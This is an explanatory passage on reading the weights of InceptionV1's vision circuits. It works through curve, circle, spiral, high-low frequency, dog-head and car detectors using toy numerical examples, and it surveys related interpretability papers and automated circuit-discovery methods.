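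Rescaling the curve detector changes all its output grids by the same factor, so its clients stay in the same order. Rescaling a client can change their order, because the client's input weights include its grid from the curve detector. In an example with two invented clients, P and Q, the curve detector typically fires at 2, and "all inputs" means the same product of norm and typical activation, summed over every neuron that feeds the client.

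| | Client P | Client Q |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of the grid from the curve detector | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Norm × typical activation | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| The same product for all inputs | 18 | 1.2 |
| Curve detector's share | 10% | 50% |

The curve detector's connection to P has three times the L2 norm of its connection to Q, but it supplies 50 per cent of Q's total input and only 10 per cent of P's. Dividing P's input weights and bias by ten and multiplying its output weights by ten leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, yet the norm for P falls from 0.9 to 0.09, which puts Q first. The shares stay the same because all of P's inputs shrink by the same factor.

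Comparing different features for the same client requires a different correction: multiplying each norm by the feature's typical activation. Suppose that a circle detector has a norm of 0.8 from one curve detector and 0.3 from another. The first has the larger norm, but if it typically fires at 0.5 and the second at 4, the products are 0.4 and 1.2, so the second ranks higher.

A neuron's "typical" activation can mean its average while firing or its average over all cases. Neuron 379, a curve detector, fires in 11 per cent of cases, so if its average activation while firing is 2, its average over all cases is 0.22. The first average is better for measuring what the neuron contributes when there is a curve, and the second for measuring how much it contributes overall. A rare feature will rank very differently under the two. Using either average removes the arbitrary scale, but neither accounts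 for which inputs fire at the same time, so the shares are still only a rough guide.

Training may limit the arbitrariness somewhat. Many training procedures add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. For one neuron, with sums of squares $A$ for its input weights and $B$ for its output weights, rescaling changes the penalty to

$$c^2A + \frac{B}{c^2}$$

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, so such a penalty pushes each neuron towards a balance between its input and output weights. But it doesn't make all neurons equally active or give all clients the same total input. The raw norm is still sensible for choosing which grids to look at first, but a grid's position in the list doesn't measure reliance.

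### Comparing many grids at once

A set of grids that varies in a regular way is harder to dismiss as a coincidence than a single grid with weights in the right places. The circuits researchers therefore use small multiples, which are many little charts with the same layout. To compare two families of neurons, the earlier neurons go down the side and the later ones along the top, both in order of orientation, and the grid for each pair goes where its row and column meet. Ten curve detectors and eight later neurons would make 80 grids on one page. All the grids must share one colour scale, or a faint grid will look as strong as its neighbours.

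For example, Olah and colleagues found that when an early curve detector in mixed3a and a full curve detector in mixed3b have matching orientations, the weights between them are positive along a curve, with zeros or small negative weights around it. When the orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative. When they are close but not equal, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the early detector fits better. The pattern rotates with the preferred orientation.

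These published grids show input positions relative to the mixed3b neuron, so they have to be rotated 180 degrees for a forward reading. If a full detector responds to an arch, its stored grid has positive weights in the shape of an arch, and the forward version has the shape of a cup. The shape flips because an early detector that fires on the left foot of an arch is below and to the left of the arch's centre, so it has to excite the full detector above and to the right of it.

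When a neuron has hundreds of clients rather than a family of eight, a reader can group the connections by non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF. This method approximates a large table of numbers as a sum of a few patterns, each of which can only be added, never subtracted. *Visualizing Weights* applies it mainly to input weights, but it works equally well forwards. For one neuron and 48 clients with 5×5 windows, make a table $V$ with a row for each of the 25 offsets and a column for each client, and look for two smaller tables with no negative entries:

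$$V \approx SF$$

With three patterns, $S$ has 25 rows and three columns and describes where each pattern lies in the window. $F$ has three rows and 48 columns and gives the amount of each pattern in each client's grid. Real weights can be positive or negative, so one option is to enter the excitatory and inhibitory parts as separate columns.

Suppose a curve detector's weights to three downstream neurons, at the offsets "above" and "below", are (0.6, 0), (0, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.2). Two patterns reproduce these exactly, one with all its weight above and the other with all its weight below. The first neuron's weights contain only the "above" pattern, the second's contain only the "below" pattern, and the third's combine 0.3 of "above" with 0.2 of "below". With 48 downstream neurons, the same calculation might sort most of them into a few groups, which the reader can then label. Two patterns account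 for much of the input to the entire family of neurons that respond to a change from coarse to fine texture.

Three patterns are convenient because each offset then has three numbers, which a program can display as red, green and blue, turning a whole set of grids into one coloured picture. *Weight Banding*, another article in the Circuits thread, uses this kind of picture to study horizontal stripes that consistently appear in the final convolutional layer of networks with global average pooling, a step that averages each channel over the entire image. InceptionV1 has these stripes in mixed5b, so output weights into that layer can be expected to look striped whatever the feature. A striped grid there isn't evidence that the feature is used in rows.

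The patterns are sometimes hard to interpret. A single pattern can combine several unrelated kinds of neuron, which leaves the reader with the same labelling problem as before. Each pattern is also a mixture of neurons, while ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so it is difficult to work out what happens to the pattern in the next step. And if every neuron has its own set of patterns, the reader has to convert the readings back into neurons before combining them into an account of the whole layer.

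Another way to summarise the grids is to make an optimised image for each offset. For the car detector, *Visualizing Weights* takes the weights from all the input neurons at one position and generates an image that excites that weighted combination. The resulting grid of pictures shows car windows broadly above wheels. A forward version would combine all the clients a neuron excites at each offset. It would give a quick overview, but if a neuron excites both a circle detector and a fur detector at the same offset, a single picture may well fail to show both.

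### The weight explorer and the code

The circuits researchers also published a weight explorer for InceptionV1, which saves the reader much of this work. Clicking on a neuron's optimised image shows its weights to the 50 most strongly connected neurons in each of the previous and next layers. The explorer was partly meant to let readers look beyond the articles' hand-picked examples and judge whether they were representative. For a neuron in mixed3b, the 50 clients shown are just under a tenth of mixed4a, so a neuron's absence from the page doesn't mean that the connection is zero.

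The explorer has separate web pages for individual neurons, which Olah and colleagues link to on a Google storage server. Those pages may no longer open, but a reader can rebuild the display from the network's weights. For the labels, the reader can use Microscope, OpenAI's collection of ready-made images for every neuron in several widely studied vision models.

The original software is dated. *Visualizing Weights* came with one notebook for TensorFlow and another for PyTorch, the two main machine-learning frameworks of the time. The TensorFlow notebook relies on *Lucid*, a library that doesn't support TensorFlow 2 and whose volunteer maintainers can offer little technical help. Lucid's documentation suggests switching the notebook to TensorFlow 1, which works only where the host still provides that version. *Lucent* provides the same tools for PyTorch. Its developers describe it as pre-alpha,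 but their introductory example loads the trained InceptionV1 and draws an optimised image for neuron 476 of mixed4a in only a few lines.

It is easy to mix up the axes when moving between frameworks, because TensorFlow orders a weight array as height, width, input, output, while PyTorch uses output, input, height, width. A program that confuses height with width will still produce plausible grids, but with every pattern reflected across the diagonal. The car detector is a convenient test for this. In the stored grid from neuron 373 of mixed4b to neuron 447 of mixed4c, the positive weights should be towards the bottom, where the wheels are. If they are at the side, the program has swapped the axes, and if they are at the top, it has already rotated the grid for reading forwards.

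## What do curve detectors feed, and how do curves become circles and spirals?

Four consecutive layers of InceptionV1, from conv2d2 to mixed4a, have neurons that respond to curves. The ten full curve detectors are in the third layer, mixed3b. They and the circle detectors in the same layer get their input from smaller, cruder curve detectors in mixed3a. The full curve detectors then feed neurons in mixed4a.

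| Curves in | Clients in | What the clients respond to | Published evidence for the connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | mixed3a | small circles, eyes | weights of a small circle detector |
| mixed3a | mixed3b | full curves | weights between several pairs of curve detectors |
| mixed3a | mixed3b | circles, evolutes, S-shapes, spirals, divots | weights of an evolute detector, a sketch for the others |
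| mixed3b | mixed4a | large circles, large evolutes | weights of one detector of each kind |
| mixed3b | mixed4a | complex shapes, three-dimensional geometry | a general description |

An evolute here is a ring of curves that face away from the middle, and a divot is a sharp curve that sticks out. The circuits researchers printed only a few of the weights behind this table, and they chose examples that were easy to follow. Their sketch for spirals, S-shapes and divots illustrates how the curves might fit together, but it contains no measurements.

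### Circles at several sizes

The smallest circle detector in the network is in conv2d2 and is built from edge detectors in the previous layer, without any curve detectors. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) shows how its weights work. Edges excite it when they are at right angles to a line drawn from the centre to their position. Edges that run along that line instead excite another neuron, which responds to lines spreading out from a point.

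Edge detectors are less useful than curve detectors for telling a circle from an evolute. The outline is horizontal at the top of both shapes, but on a circle it bends down at both ends, like an arch, and on an evolute it bends up, like a cup. A detector of short horizontal edges responds to both. Many closely spaced edge detectors could still separate the two shapes, but a curve detector does so directly because its response depends on which way the line bends.

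The first curve detectors are also in conv2d2. Some respond best to several nested curves in the same orientation, which probably helps later detectors tolerate a wide range of radii. Others respond both to curves and to a long line with short lines sticking out of it, an early form of combing. A small circle detector in mixed3a combines curves and the tiny circle detector from conv2d2.

In their article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues show much the same arrangement twice more, with curves feeding a medium-sized evolute detector in mixed3b and then a large circle detector and a large evolute detector in mixed4a. Neighbouring cells are 8 pixels apart in both mixed3a and mixed3b, so the step from small to medium shapes must come from inputs that cover more of the image or from a wider window, not from a coarser grid. The spacing doubles to 16 pixels only in mixed4a.

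### From early curves to full curves

The best-documented connection is between the early and full curve detectors. Its weights are positive along the arc for similar orientations and negative for opposite ones. Olah and colleagues call the short curves that excite the full detector "tangent curves". Each touches the longer arc and runs in roughly the same direction, so the full detector responds to a chain of overlapping short curves.

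The inhibition may help clean up the signal. Curve detectors in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond weakly to curves rotated by 180 degrees. The researchers call this response an echo, and the detectors in mixed3b don't have it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early arch detector fires at 4 for an arch and 1 for a cup, and an early cup detector does the reverse. At one point on its arc, a full arch detector has a weight of 0.5 from the early arch detector and −0.3 from the early cup detector. For an arch, the inputs add up to 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. For a cup, they add up to 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.7, which ReLU turns into zero if nothing else contributes. Without the negative weight, the cup would add 0.5, so the early arch detector's weak response to cups would carry over to the full detector.

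The behaviour of neuron 379 on real photographs fits this account. Its total before ReLU is usually near zero for images with straight lines or no arcs. The lowest totals come from images with curves more than 45 degrees away from its preferred orientation. So a curve in the wrong orientation suppresses the neuron more than the absence of a curve does, as expected from the negative weights.

### A circle detector with eight inputs

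A toy example with eight curve detectors, named after compass points, shows how oriented arcs can make a circle. N responds to an arc shaped like the top of a circle, E to one shaped like the right side, and so on. The circle detector has a 3×3 window, with one cell in the middle and eight around it.

Each curve detector has a weight of +1 in the cell where its arc would lie on a ring, and −0.5 in the cell directly opposite. The stored grids for three of them are:

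$$N:\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&0\\0&-0.5&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad NE:\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\0&0&0\\-0.5&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad E:\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\-0.5&0&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The other five grids continue the rotation. In the first grid, the top of a circle excites the circle detector one cell below it and inhibits the detector one cell above it. The circle detector has a bias of −5, and each curve detector fires at 1 wherever its arc is present.

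| Picture | Weighted inputs | Total with bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| full circle | 8 × 1 = 8 | 3 | 3 |
| half circle | 4 × 1 = 4 | −1 | 0 |
| evolute | 8 × (−0.5) = −4 | −9 | 0 |
| texture with all eight arcs in every outer cell | 8 × (1 − 0.5) = 4 | −1 | 0 |

The bias alone rejects the half circle. The negative weights are needed to reject the texture, which might be fish scales or tight curls of hair. Such a texture has every arc in the right place for a circle, but also every arc in the wrong place. Without the negative weights, its total would be 8 − 5 = 3, the same as for the circle.

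The detector only adds up its inputs, so it can respond just as strongly when part of the circle is missing. A half circle with enough contrast to make its four detectors fire at 2 gives 8 − 5 = 3, again the same as the full circle. Real shape detectors have a similar weakness. Those in conv2d2, for example, fire moderately for incomplete versions of their shapes.

A stricter bias would help with that, but it could also make the detector miss incomplete circles. With a bias of −7, the toy detector would output only 1 for a full circle and 0 for a circle missing one arc, such as a plate partly hidden by a fork. With a bias of −5, it still outputs 2 for the incomplete circle.

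### Evolutes, S-shapes and spirals

Swapping the two weights in each grid turns the circle detector into an evolute detector. The N detector now has +1 in the bottom cell and −0.5 in the top one. With the same bias, an evolute gives 3 and a circle gives −9 before ReLU, the reverse of the circle detector's outputs.

Both clients have the same eight inputs, and every grid has the same L2 norm, $\sqrt{1^2+0.5^2}\approx1.12$. The two would therefore tie in a ranking of any detector's clients by norm. The grids also contain the same two weights, so only the positions of those weights distinguish a circle from its near opposite.

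Two curve detectors are enough to make several other shapes. W responds to an arc like an opening bracket, and E to one like a closing bracket:

| Position of "(" | Position of ")" | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| left | right | sides of a circle |
| right | left | hourglass |
| above | below | S |
| below | above | mirrored S |

An S detector could give W a weight of +1 from above and −0.5 from below, give E the reverse, and have a bias of −1. An S gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the detector fires. It doesn't fire for a mirrored S, which gives −0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = −2, or for a single long "(" that fills both positions, which gives 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

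An S looks the same after a 180-degree rotation, but its mirror image is a different shape, so a network needs two detectors to recognize both. Olah and colleagues include InceptionV1's S-curve detectors among their examples of features that come in left-right mirrored pairs.

A spiral also depends on how far each arc is from the centre. For example, a spiral could wind outwards clockwise, starting one cell above the centre and moving out by one cell per turn. In a 5×5 window, after rounding to whole cells, its arcs are N one cell above the centre, E one cell to the right, S two cells below, W two cells to the left, and N again two cells above. If each of these has a weight of +1 and the bias is −4, the spiral gives 5 − 4 = 1.

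Two circles, one inside the other, contain the same five arcs and would also give 1. But the circles have three arcs that the spiral lacks: S one cell below, W one cell to the left, and E two cells to the right. Giving each of these a weight of −0.5 brings the total for the circles to 5 − 1.5 − 4 = −0.5, so the detector does not fire. It also does not fire for a spiral that winds the other way, which gives 3 − 1 − 4 = −2.

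This design works only if one curve detector can respond to both the tight inner arc and the wider outer one. The mixed3b detectors respond to a fairly wide range of radii, and if those in mixed3a do as well, the network has suitable inputs for spirals. If a real spiral detector works like the toy, the positive weights in its grids should move away from the centre as the preferred orientation turns, and some grids should have positive weights at two distances. A circle detector's positive weights should stay at about the same distance all the way round. But the grids have only two cells on each side of the centre, so the difference could be hard to see.

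### How an oriented family can feed a client that ignores orientation

The toy circle detector gives the same output however the picture is rotated, even though each curve detector responds to one range of orientations. If the picture rotates 45 degrees clockwise, the arc that excited N in the top cell now excites NE in the upper-right cell, where NE also has a weight of +1. Each of the other arcs also contributes the same amount as before, so the total doesn't change.

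The weights have this property because each grid is a rotated copy of the one before:

$$w[Rd,\;i+1] = w[d,\;i]$$

Here $R$ moves an offset one cell clockwise around the ring, and $i+1$ is the next detector around the compass, with N following NW. Rotating the picture only reorders the products in the sum.

This is a case of equivariance. A function $f$ is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as making a corresponding change to its output:

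$$f(g\cdot x) = g\cdot f(x)$$

For the curve detectors, $x$ is the picture, $f(x)$ is the list of their activations at one position, and $g$ is a rotation about that position. On the left side of the equation, $g$ turns the picture, and on the right, it moves each activation to the detector for the new orientation. A downstream neuron is invariant if its activation stays the same when the picture turns, as the circle detector's does. Olah and colleagues describe the curve-to-circle connection as an "equivariant→invariant" circuit.

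Rotating grids show that the client ignores orientation, but a reader still has to look at where the positive weights are to tell whether it detects a circle, an evolute or any single curve. The evolute detector's grids follow the same rotation rule. So would the grids of a neuron with a weight of +1 from all eight curve detectors in the middle cell and a bias of −0.5, which would fire for a single curve in any orientation.

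If the client has a preferred orientation of its own, as a full curve detector does, the rule includes the client as well:

$$w[Rd,\;i+1,\;o+1] = w[d,\;i,\;o]$$

Only the difference between the two orientations then matters. Olah and colleagues' example uses four early and four full curve detectors at 90-degree intervals. If the symmetry were exact, the 16 grids between them would reduce to four patterns, for orientations that match, are opposite, or differ by a quarter turn in either direction. The other 12 grids would be rotated copies of these.

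Real weights follow the rule only approximately. A square grid of cells fits onto itself only when turned by a multiple of 90 degrees, but ten evenly spaced curve detectors would be 36 degrees apart, and the real ones aren't quite evenly spaced. The researchers chose their four detectors for clean weights and even spacing, and they warn that one member of a family may be connected slightly differently from the rest. So a circle detector might respond more to a circle with a gap on the left than to one with a gap at the top.

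### Evidence for the symmetry

In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) tested the symmetry of features in mixed3b without relying on hand-picked neurons. She trained a model to take the layer's activations for an image and predict its activations for 16 rotated versions of that image and their mirror images. Each feature the model learned, usually a pattern across several neurons, includes a record of how it changes as the image rotates. Curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature matched itself after half a turn. By the same test, a circle feature should match itself after any rotation, and an S-shape after half a turn.

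The learned features also formed groups that largely matched the families the circuits researchers had sorted by hand. One group contained divots and corners, ranging gradually from rounded to angular. Gorton used activations rather than weights, so her results support the families and their symmetries but don't show which neurons feed which.

In a different approach, the circuits researchers built rotational symmetry into a network by making half its neurons come in 16 rotated copies and the other half respond the same way regardless of rotation. Because nobody had tuned it, the network classified images very badly, but its mixed3b layer still developed curve, boundary and divot detectors like those in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues regard this as a successful and far from trivial prediction. However, they compared only the features, not the weights between curves and circles.

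### Curve detectors built by hand

Another way to test an account of a circuit is to build the circuit. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares InceptionV1's curve detectors with artificial ones whose weights were set by hand. The artificial version has around 50,000 parameters. According to Olah, it has hundreds of neurons across five layers, and a small Python program fills in the weights.

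The design combines edge detectors into rough lines, then into lines and early curves, and finally into full curves. At each stage, earlier detectors excite a later one from positions along the outline of the shape it detects. Much of the network consists of rotated copies of the same few patterns, which cuts the amount a person has to understand by a factor of about 50.

When the researchers showed both sets of detectors synthetic curves, the artificial ones responded much like the originals across a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence that excitation along the arc is enough to detect a curve in a simple drawing. But the artificial detectors work less well across different colours and textures, so the original network must do something the simplified design leaves out.

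The artificial network stops at the curve detectors, so it doesn't test the neurons they feed. One could add a circle detector with weights set from the rotating pattern and compare its responses with those of the original. One could also feed the hand-built curve signals into the real mixed4a, in place of the originals, and see whether its circle detectors still work.

### A shared branch

The 30 curve-related features in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b include the ten curve detectors, as well as circles, spirals, S-shapes and "double curves", which respond to curves in two orientations. The curve detectors can't feed the others because they are all in the same layer, so the grouping suggests that they share inputs. The whole branch receives mixed3a through the same 32 bottleneck channels, and all of these features depend on where the early curves are.

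*Branch Specialization* suggests that training reinforces such a grouping. If the first part of a branch happens to carry useful information about curves, the second part tends to form features that need curves, which makes the curve information in the first part more useful. The same branch also has disproportionately many boundary, eye and fur detectors, many of which use some of the same components.

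The researchers put the odds against this happening by chance at more than 10²⁰ to one. The branch has a fifth of the layer's neurons, so the probability that 30 independent features would all end up there is about $0.2^{30}\approx10^{-21}$. But rotated copies of one feature aren't really independent, because whatever draws one into a branch will probably draw in the rest. If we count the 30 features as only six independent groups, the probability rises to $0.2^6$, or one in 15,625, which still makes chance an unlikely explanation.

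In mixed4a, the 5×5 branch seems to specialise in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry. This is the researchers' impression rather than a count, because they had no full list of what that layer's neurons detect.

### Neuron 406 and the move to three dimensions

Mixed4a is the first layer with detectors for three-dimensional geometry. One of them, neuron 406, looks like a curve detector but responds to the tops of cups and pans. If the layer numbers its neurons in the order the block joins its branches, neuron 406 is in the 5×5 branch, which would contain neurons 400 to 447.

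The round rim of a cup looks like an ellipse when seen at a slant. The near and far edges are long, shallow arcs, and the outline turns sharply at the left and right ends. A detector for this shape could use the same curve detectors as a circle detector, but with the ring of positive weights squashed vertically. N arcs would excite it from just above the centre, S arcs from just below, and W and E arcs from further out at the sides.

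A plain curve detector would instead have positive weights along a single arc and negative weights from the opposite orientation. The ellipse would also help explain neuron 406's puzzling responses at two other angles, because an ellipse contains arcs in several orientations. The grids from mixed3b would provide a test that doesn't depend on photographs.

### How much of a circle detector comes from curves?

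A diagram of a few curve detectors around a circle leaves out the circle detector's other inputs. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) raise this objection to such diagrams in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, using the car detector as their example. They ask what justifies the choice of connections, and how much of the neuron's original behaviour would remain if only those connections were kept.

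Their own method scores each grid of weights by its estimated effect on the chosen neuron, removes the lowest-scoring grids, and compares the neuron's activations before and after on 2,000 images. For one neuron in AlexNet, an older image classifier, they kept only 13 of the 12,864 grids that lead up to it, and the activations remained highly correlated with the originals. Choosing grids by estimated effect generally worked better than choosing them by the size of their weights.

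Hamblin and colleagues also split a circle detector's circuit into excitatory and inhibitory parts, matching the division between the +1 and −0.5 weights in the toy example. The circuits researchers published grids of weights for InceptionV1's circle detectors but no comparable figure, so it remains unclear how much of those neurons' activity depends on curve detectors.

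## What has the method shown about features other than curves?

After curves, the best-measured case is a family of fifteen neurons in mixed3a that the circuits researchers had not expected to find. Each one fires when its window contains fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. The brightness of fine texture changes many times over a short distance, which engineers call a high frequency, so the researchers named these neurons high-low frequency detectors. Their output weights suggest that they help find the edges of objects.

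### Fifteen detectors of a change in texture

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) includes the photographs that most activate one of these detectors, neuron 136. Many show a sharp object in front of a blurred background, such as a hummingbird's head feathers or the metal lattice of a microphone. Others show the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, or the lettering of a watermark. These neurons can fire wherever the texture changes, even if no object ends there, so their inputs alone wouldn't justify calling them boundary detectors.

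The researchers also made artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, and varied the angle and the ratio between the two patterns' frequencies. Each of the fifteen neurons responded to a limited range of angles, and together they covered the full 360 degrees.

Two groups of neurons in conv2d2 supply most of the input to the family of high-low frequency detectors. One group responds to fine textures and the other to coarse ones, and neither is very sensitive to orientation. Each detector gets its orientation from the arrangement of its weights. The fine group excites it on one side and inhibits it on the other, while the coarse group does the reverse. A fine-texture neuron's weights to each detector therefore form much the same half-positive, half-negative grid, rotated to a different angle for each one. The curve-to-circle circuit has the opposite arrangement,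 with oriented neurons feeding a neuron that responds regardless of orientation.

The bottleneck between conv2d2 and mixed3a may make the two groups look tidier than they are, because it forces all the input through a few channels. But the researchers found similar groups in other networks that don't have this bottleneck.

### What boundary detectors do with the signal

To find the family's main clients in mixed3b, the researchers ranked neurons by the L2 norm of their weights from all fifteen detectors at once:

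$$\sqrt{\sum_{i\in H}\sum_d w[d,i,o]^2}$$

Here $H$ is the set of fifteen detectors. Of the 20 neurons with the highest norms, eight help detect boundaries. These detectors also contribute to detectors of bumps, divots, and line-like and curve-like shapes. They feed into neuron 365, which responds to hourglass shapes, and neuron 276, which responds to one texture in the middle and another around it.

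The researchers call boundary detection by far the main use, which is a strong claim to base on eight neurons out of 20. How well the count supports it depends on how common boundary detectors are. If they made up a tenth of mixed3b, 20 neurons picked at random would include two on average, so eight would be clearly more than expected. If they made up a third, a random 20 would include about seven. The ranking also depends on the arbitrary scale of each client's weights. The positions and signs of the weights are better evidence.

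Neuron 345 responds to vertical boundaries. It gets input from edge detectors, colour-contrast detectors, neurons that respond to the ends of lines, and high-low frequency detectors. Its weights from the vertically oriented high-low frequency detectors are positive along a vertical line, and they are about the same whether the fine texture is on the left or the right. Three other object boundary detectors in mixed3b, neurons 151, 368 and 376, also have similar weights from high-low frequency detectors that differ only in which side has the fine texture.

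This makes sense for a boundary detector, since an object can be more or less textured than its background. It is less obvious why mixed3a should keep the two cases apart if the next layer treats them alike. The reason is probably that a single neuron can't cover both. Let $c$ be the amount by which the left side is finer than the right. A weighted sum that rises with $c$ must fall when the sides swap, so one neuron computes roughly $\text{ReLU}(c)$ and another $\text{ReLU}(-c)$. A client that gives both the same weight $w$ receives

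$$w\,\text{ReLU}(c) + w\,\text{ReLU}(-c) = w\,|c|$$

With $w=0.4$, the client gets 1.2 whether $c$ is 3 or −3. Without the ReLU in each detector, the two terms would cancel, which is why expanded weights can fail to show this connection.

Some of the weights are negative, and neuron 314, which the researchers describe as a double boundary detector, suggests a possible use for them. High-low frequency detectors at some angles and positions excite it, and those at others inhibit it. Again, it matters little which side has the fine detail. The researchers interpret a strong positive weight as a place where the object should end, and a strong negative weight as a place where it should continue.

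Suppose a neuron detects an upright post. In this example with invented numbers, a change of texture along the left side adds 1.5 to the neuron's total, a change along the right side adds another 1.5, and the bias is −1, so an unbroken post gives 2. If the texture also changes across the middle of the post, which suggests two objects, one above the other, a negative weight subtracts 1.2 and the output falls to 0.8.

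No neuron in mixed3a has to signal that the post continues. The inhibitory detectors are inactive when there is no break, but they are also inactive in front of a blank wall. Their inactivity is evidence of a post only because the sides have raised the total input.

High-low frequency detectors also exist in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, 29 to 33 per cent of the way through each network. The published comparisons cover the detectors and their inputs but not the later neurons that use them, so the evidence about that use comes from InceptionV1.

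### Triangles that serve as bundles of edges

The triangle detectors in mixed3a combine line detectors from conv2d2. Later layers often seem to use these triangle detectors only as detectors of several edges, and they seem to use other neurons for angles in the same way. Later layers also combine triangle detectors with many other inputs to detect convex boundaries, the parts of an outline that bulge outwards.

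The name "triangle detector" may correctly describe what excites the neuron most, but it poorly describes what the neuron does in ordinary photographs, where complete triangles are probably much rarer than places where a few edges meet. Weak responses to corners across thousands of images could affect the next layer more than strong responses to an occasional road sign.

The circuits researchers give this as an impression, without counting the downstream neurons, but the weight grids could be used to test it. A downstream neuron that depends on triangles, such as a gabled-roof detector, should take its input from upward-pointing triangles near the top of its window and very little from triangles that point sideways. One that depends only on several edges being present should have similar weights from triangle detectors in every orientation and from the other angle neurons.

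*High-Low Frequency Detectors* gives a smaller example where the weights are available. Neuron 181 of conv2d2 responds to a contrast between two textures, so it already looks like a simple high-low frequency detector. If neuron 70 of mixed3a used it that way, the weights between them should form a positive stripe down the middle of the window, where the texture changes. Instead, they resemble the weights from ordinary fine-texture neurons, positive on one side and negative on the other. Neuron 181 probably responds more strongly to fine texture than to coarse, and neuron 70 uses it to detect fine texture.

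### Dog heads that face left or right

About a hundred of the ImageNet categories are dog breeds, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues traced one group of these neurons across four layers. In the first three, the network has separate neurons for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, which form two mirrored pathways. At each step, the neurons in one pathway excite the next neurons in that pathway and inhibit those in the other. The pathways lead to neurons in the fourth layer that respond to a dog's head facing either way.

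The positions of the weights fit this account. Some neurons in the pathways respond to a head together with a neck, but only when the head is on the correct side. A dog facing left has its head to the left of its neck, so a left-facing head detector should excite the left-facing "head with neck" neuron at positions to the right of the head.

At the last step, both pathways excite the same downstream neuron, but from regions that extend in different directions from the centre of its window. Olah and colleagues suggest that this lets the snouts converge on one point. If the neuron fires at the snout, the rest of a left-facing head lies to the right of that point and the rest of a right-facing head lies to the left, so each pathway needs its own region.

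A simpler network could have added up eyes, fur and snouts wherever they appeared. The inhibition between the pathways makes a difference when the evidence for both directions is strong. Let $L$ and $R$ be the activations of a left-facing and a right-facing detector. If each inhibits the other's successor with full strength, the client receives $\text{ReLU}(L-R)+\text{ReLU}(R-L)$. Some invented cases:

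| Picture | $L$ | $R$ | Client's input without inhibition | With inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| head facing left | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| head facing left, slightly unclear | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| jumble of eyes, fur and snouts | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

Without inhibition, the jumble would excite the client twice as much as a real head. Inhibition makes the client behave like an exclusive "or", which responds to either input but not both. Olah and colleagues say only that the real circuit has some properties of this kind, and with weaker inhibition the jumble would still partly excite the client. Parts of heads also influence the later neurons more directly, bypassing the two pathways. The researchers planned to test their account by editing the weights, which would show how much of the behaviour depends on the pathways.

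Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". The network detects several versions of a thing separately, then combines them in a neuron that responds to any of them. The pattern appears as early as conv2d1. In the layer before, each edge filter responds to edges with the dark side on the left or to edges with the dark side on the right, but not to both. Neurons in conv2d1 add opposite filters together, so they respond to the edge either way. Neuron 345 does the same for fine texture on either side of a boundary.

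Bozoukov found what may be another case in the middle of the network, using features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. Two features in mixed4b, one for animals that face left and one for animals that face right, lead to a single animal feature in mixed4c. That feature leads to three in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs. To find these links, he removed a feature's closest activation pattern, looked for the pattern in the next layer that changed most, and matched it to the most similar feature. This does not show whether the left and right features inhibit each other. It is also unclear what the mixed4c feature detects, because he describes it as animal faces in one place and as animals near the bottom of the picture in another.

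### Wheels, windows and the role of the bias

The car detector, neuron 447 of mixed4c, combines different parts of one object. Its three strongest inputs from mixed4b are a wheel detector, a window detector and a car-body detector (neuron 491). It responds to windows above wheels, so it should respond more strongly to an upright car than to the same parts upside down.

A car needs its parts together, while the dog-head client should accept either direction alone. The positive weights can look the same in both circuits, and the difference then lies in the bias. Take two inputs that fire at 1, each with a weight of +1:

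| Inputs present | Output with a bias of −1.5 | Output with a bias of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| one | 0 | 0.5 |
| both | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The first client requires both inputs and the second accepts either. But one strong input can make up for a missing one, as in the toy circle detector, so the grids alone don't show whether neuron 447 fires for a bicycle wheel or a house window. The two dog-head pathways also inhibit each other, which suggests that their client accepts either, since one that required both would hardly ever fire.

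In the layer after mixed4c, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons, many of which mainly detect dogs. A reader therefore can't trace the feature past mixed4c by looking for a car neuron.

### Automated searches

Tracing these circuits by hand took thousands of hours, and most of the examples come from one network. Several groups have since automated the search, mostly by running example images through the network and measuring how activations affect each other, instead of ranking the stored weights.

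Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, score a pair of neurons by multiplying the earlier neuron's activation by a gradient, the rate at which the later neuron's response changes with that activation. They average each pair's score over the example images. In each layer, they then choose a fixed number of neurons with the highest total scores when paired with the chosen neurons in adjacent layers. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, work forwards from a single "root" neuron. They set its activation to zero, record which neurons in the next layer have the largest drops in activation, and repeat this from those neurons.

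Both measures are close relatives of the output weight. Suppose an earlier neuron fires at 4 and has a weight of 0.5 to a later one, at a single position in a plain convolutional layer. The total below includes its contribution of 2:

| Later neuron's total | Weight | Activation × gradient | Fall in output when the earlier neuron is zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
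| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the weight, the other two measures drop to zero when the later neuron is inactive, so they show which connections matter for the chosen images. They can miss a connection that the network doesn't use for those images.

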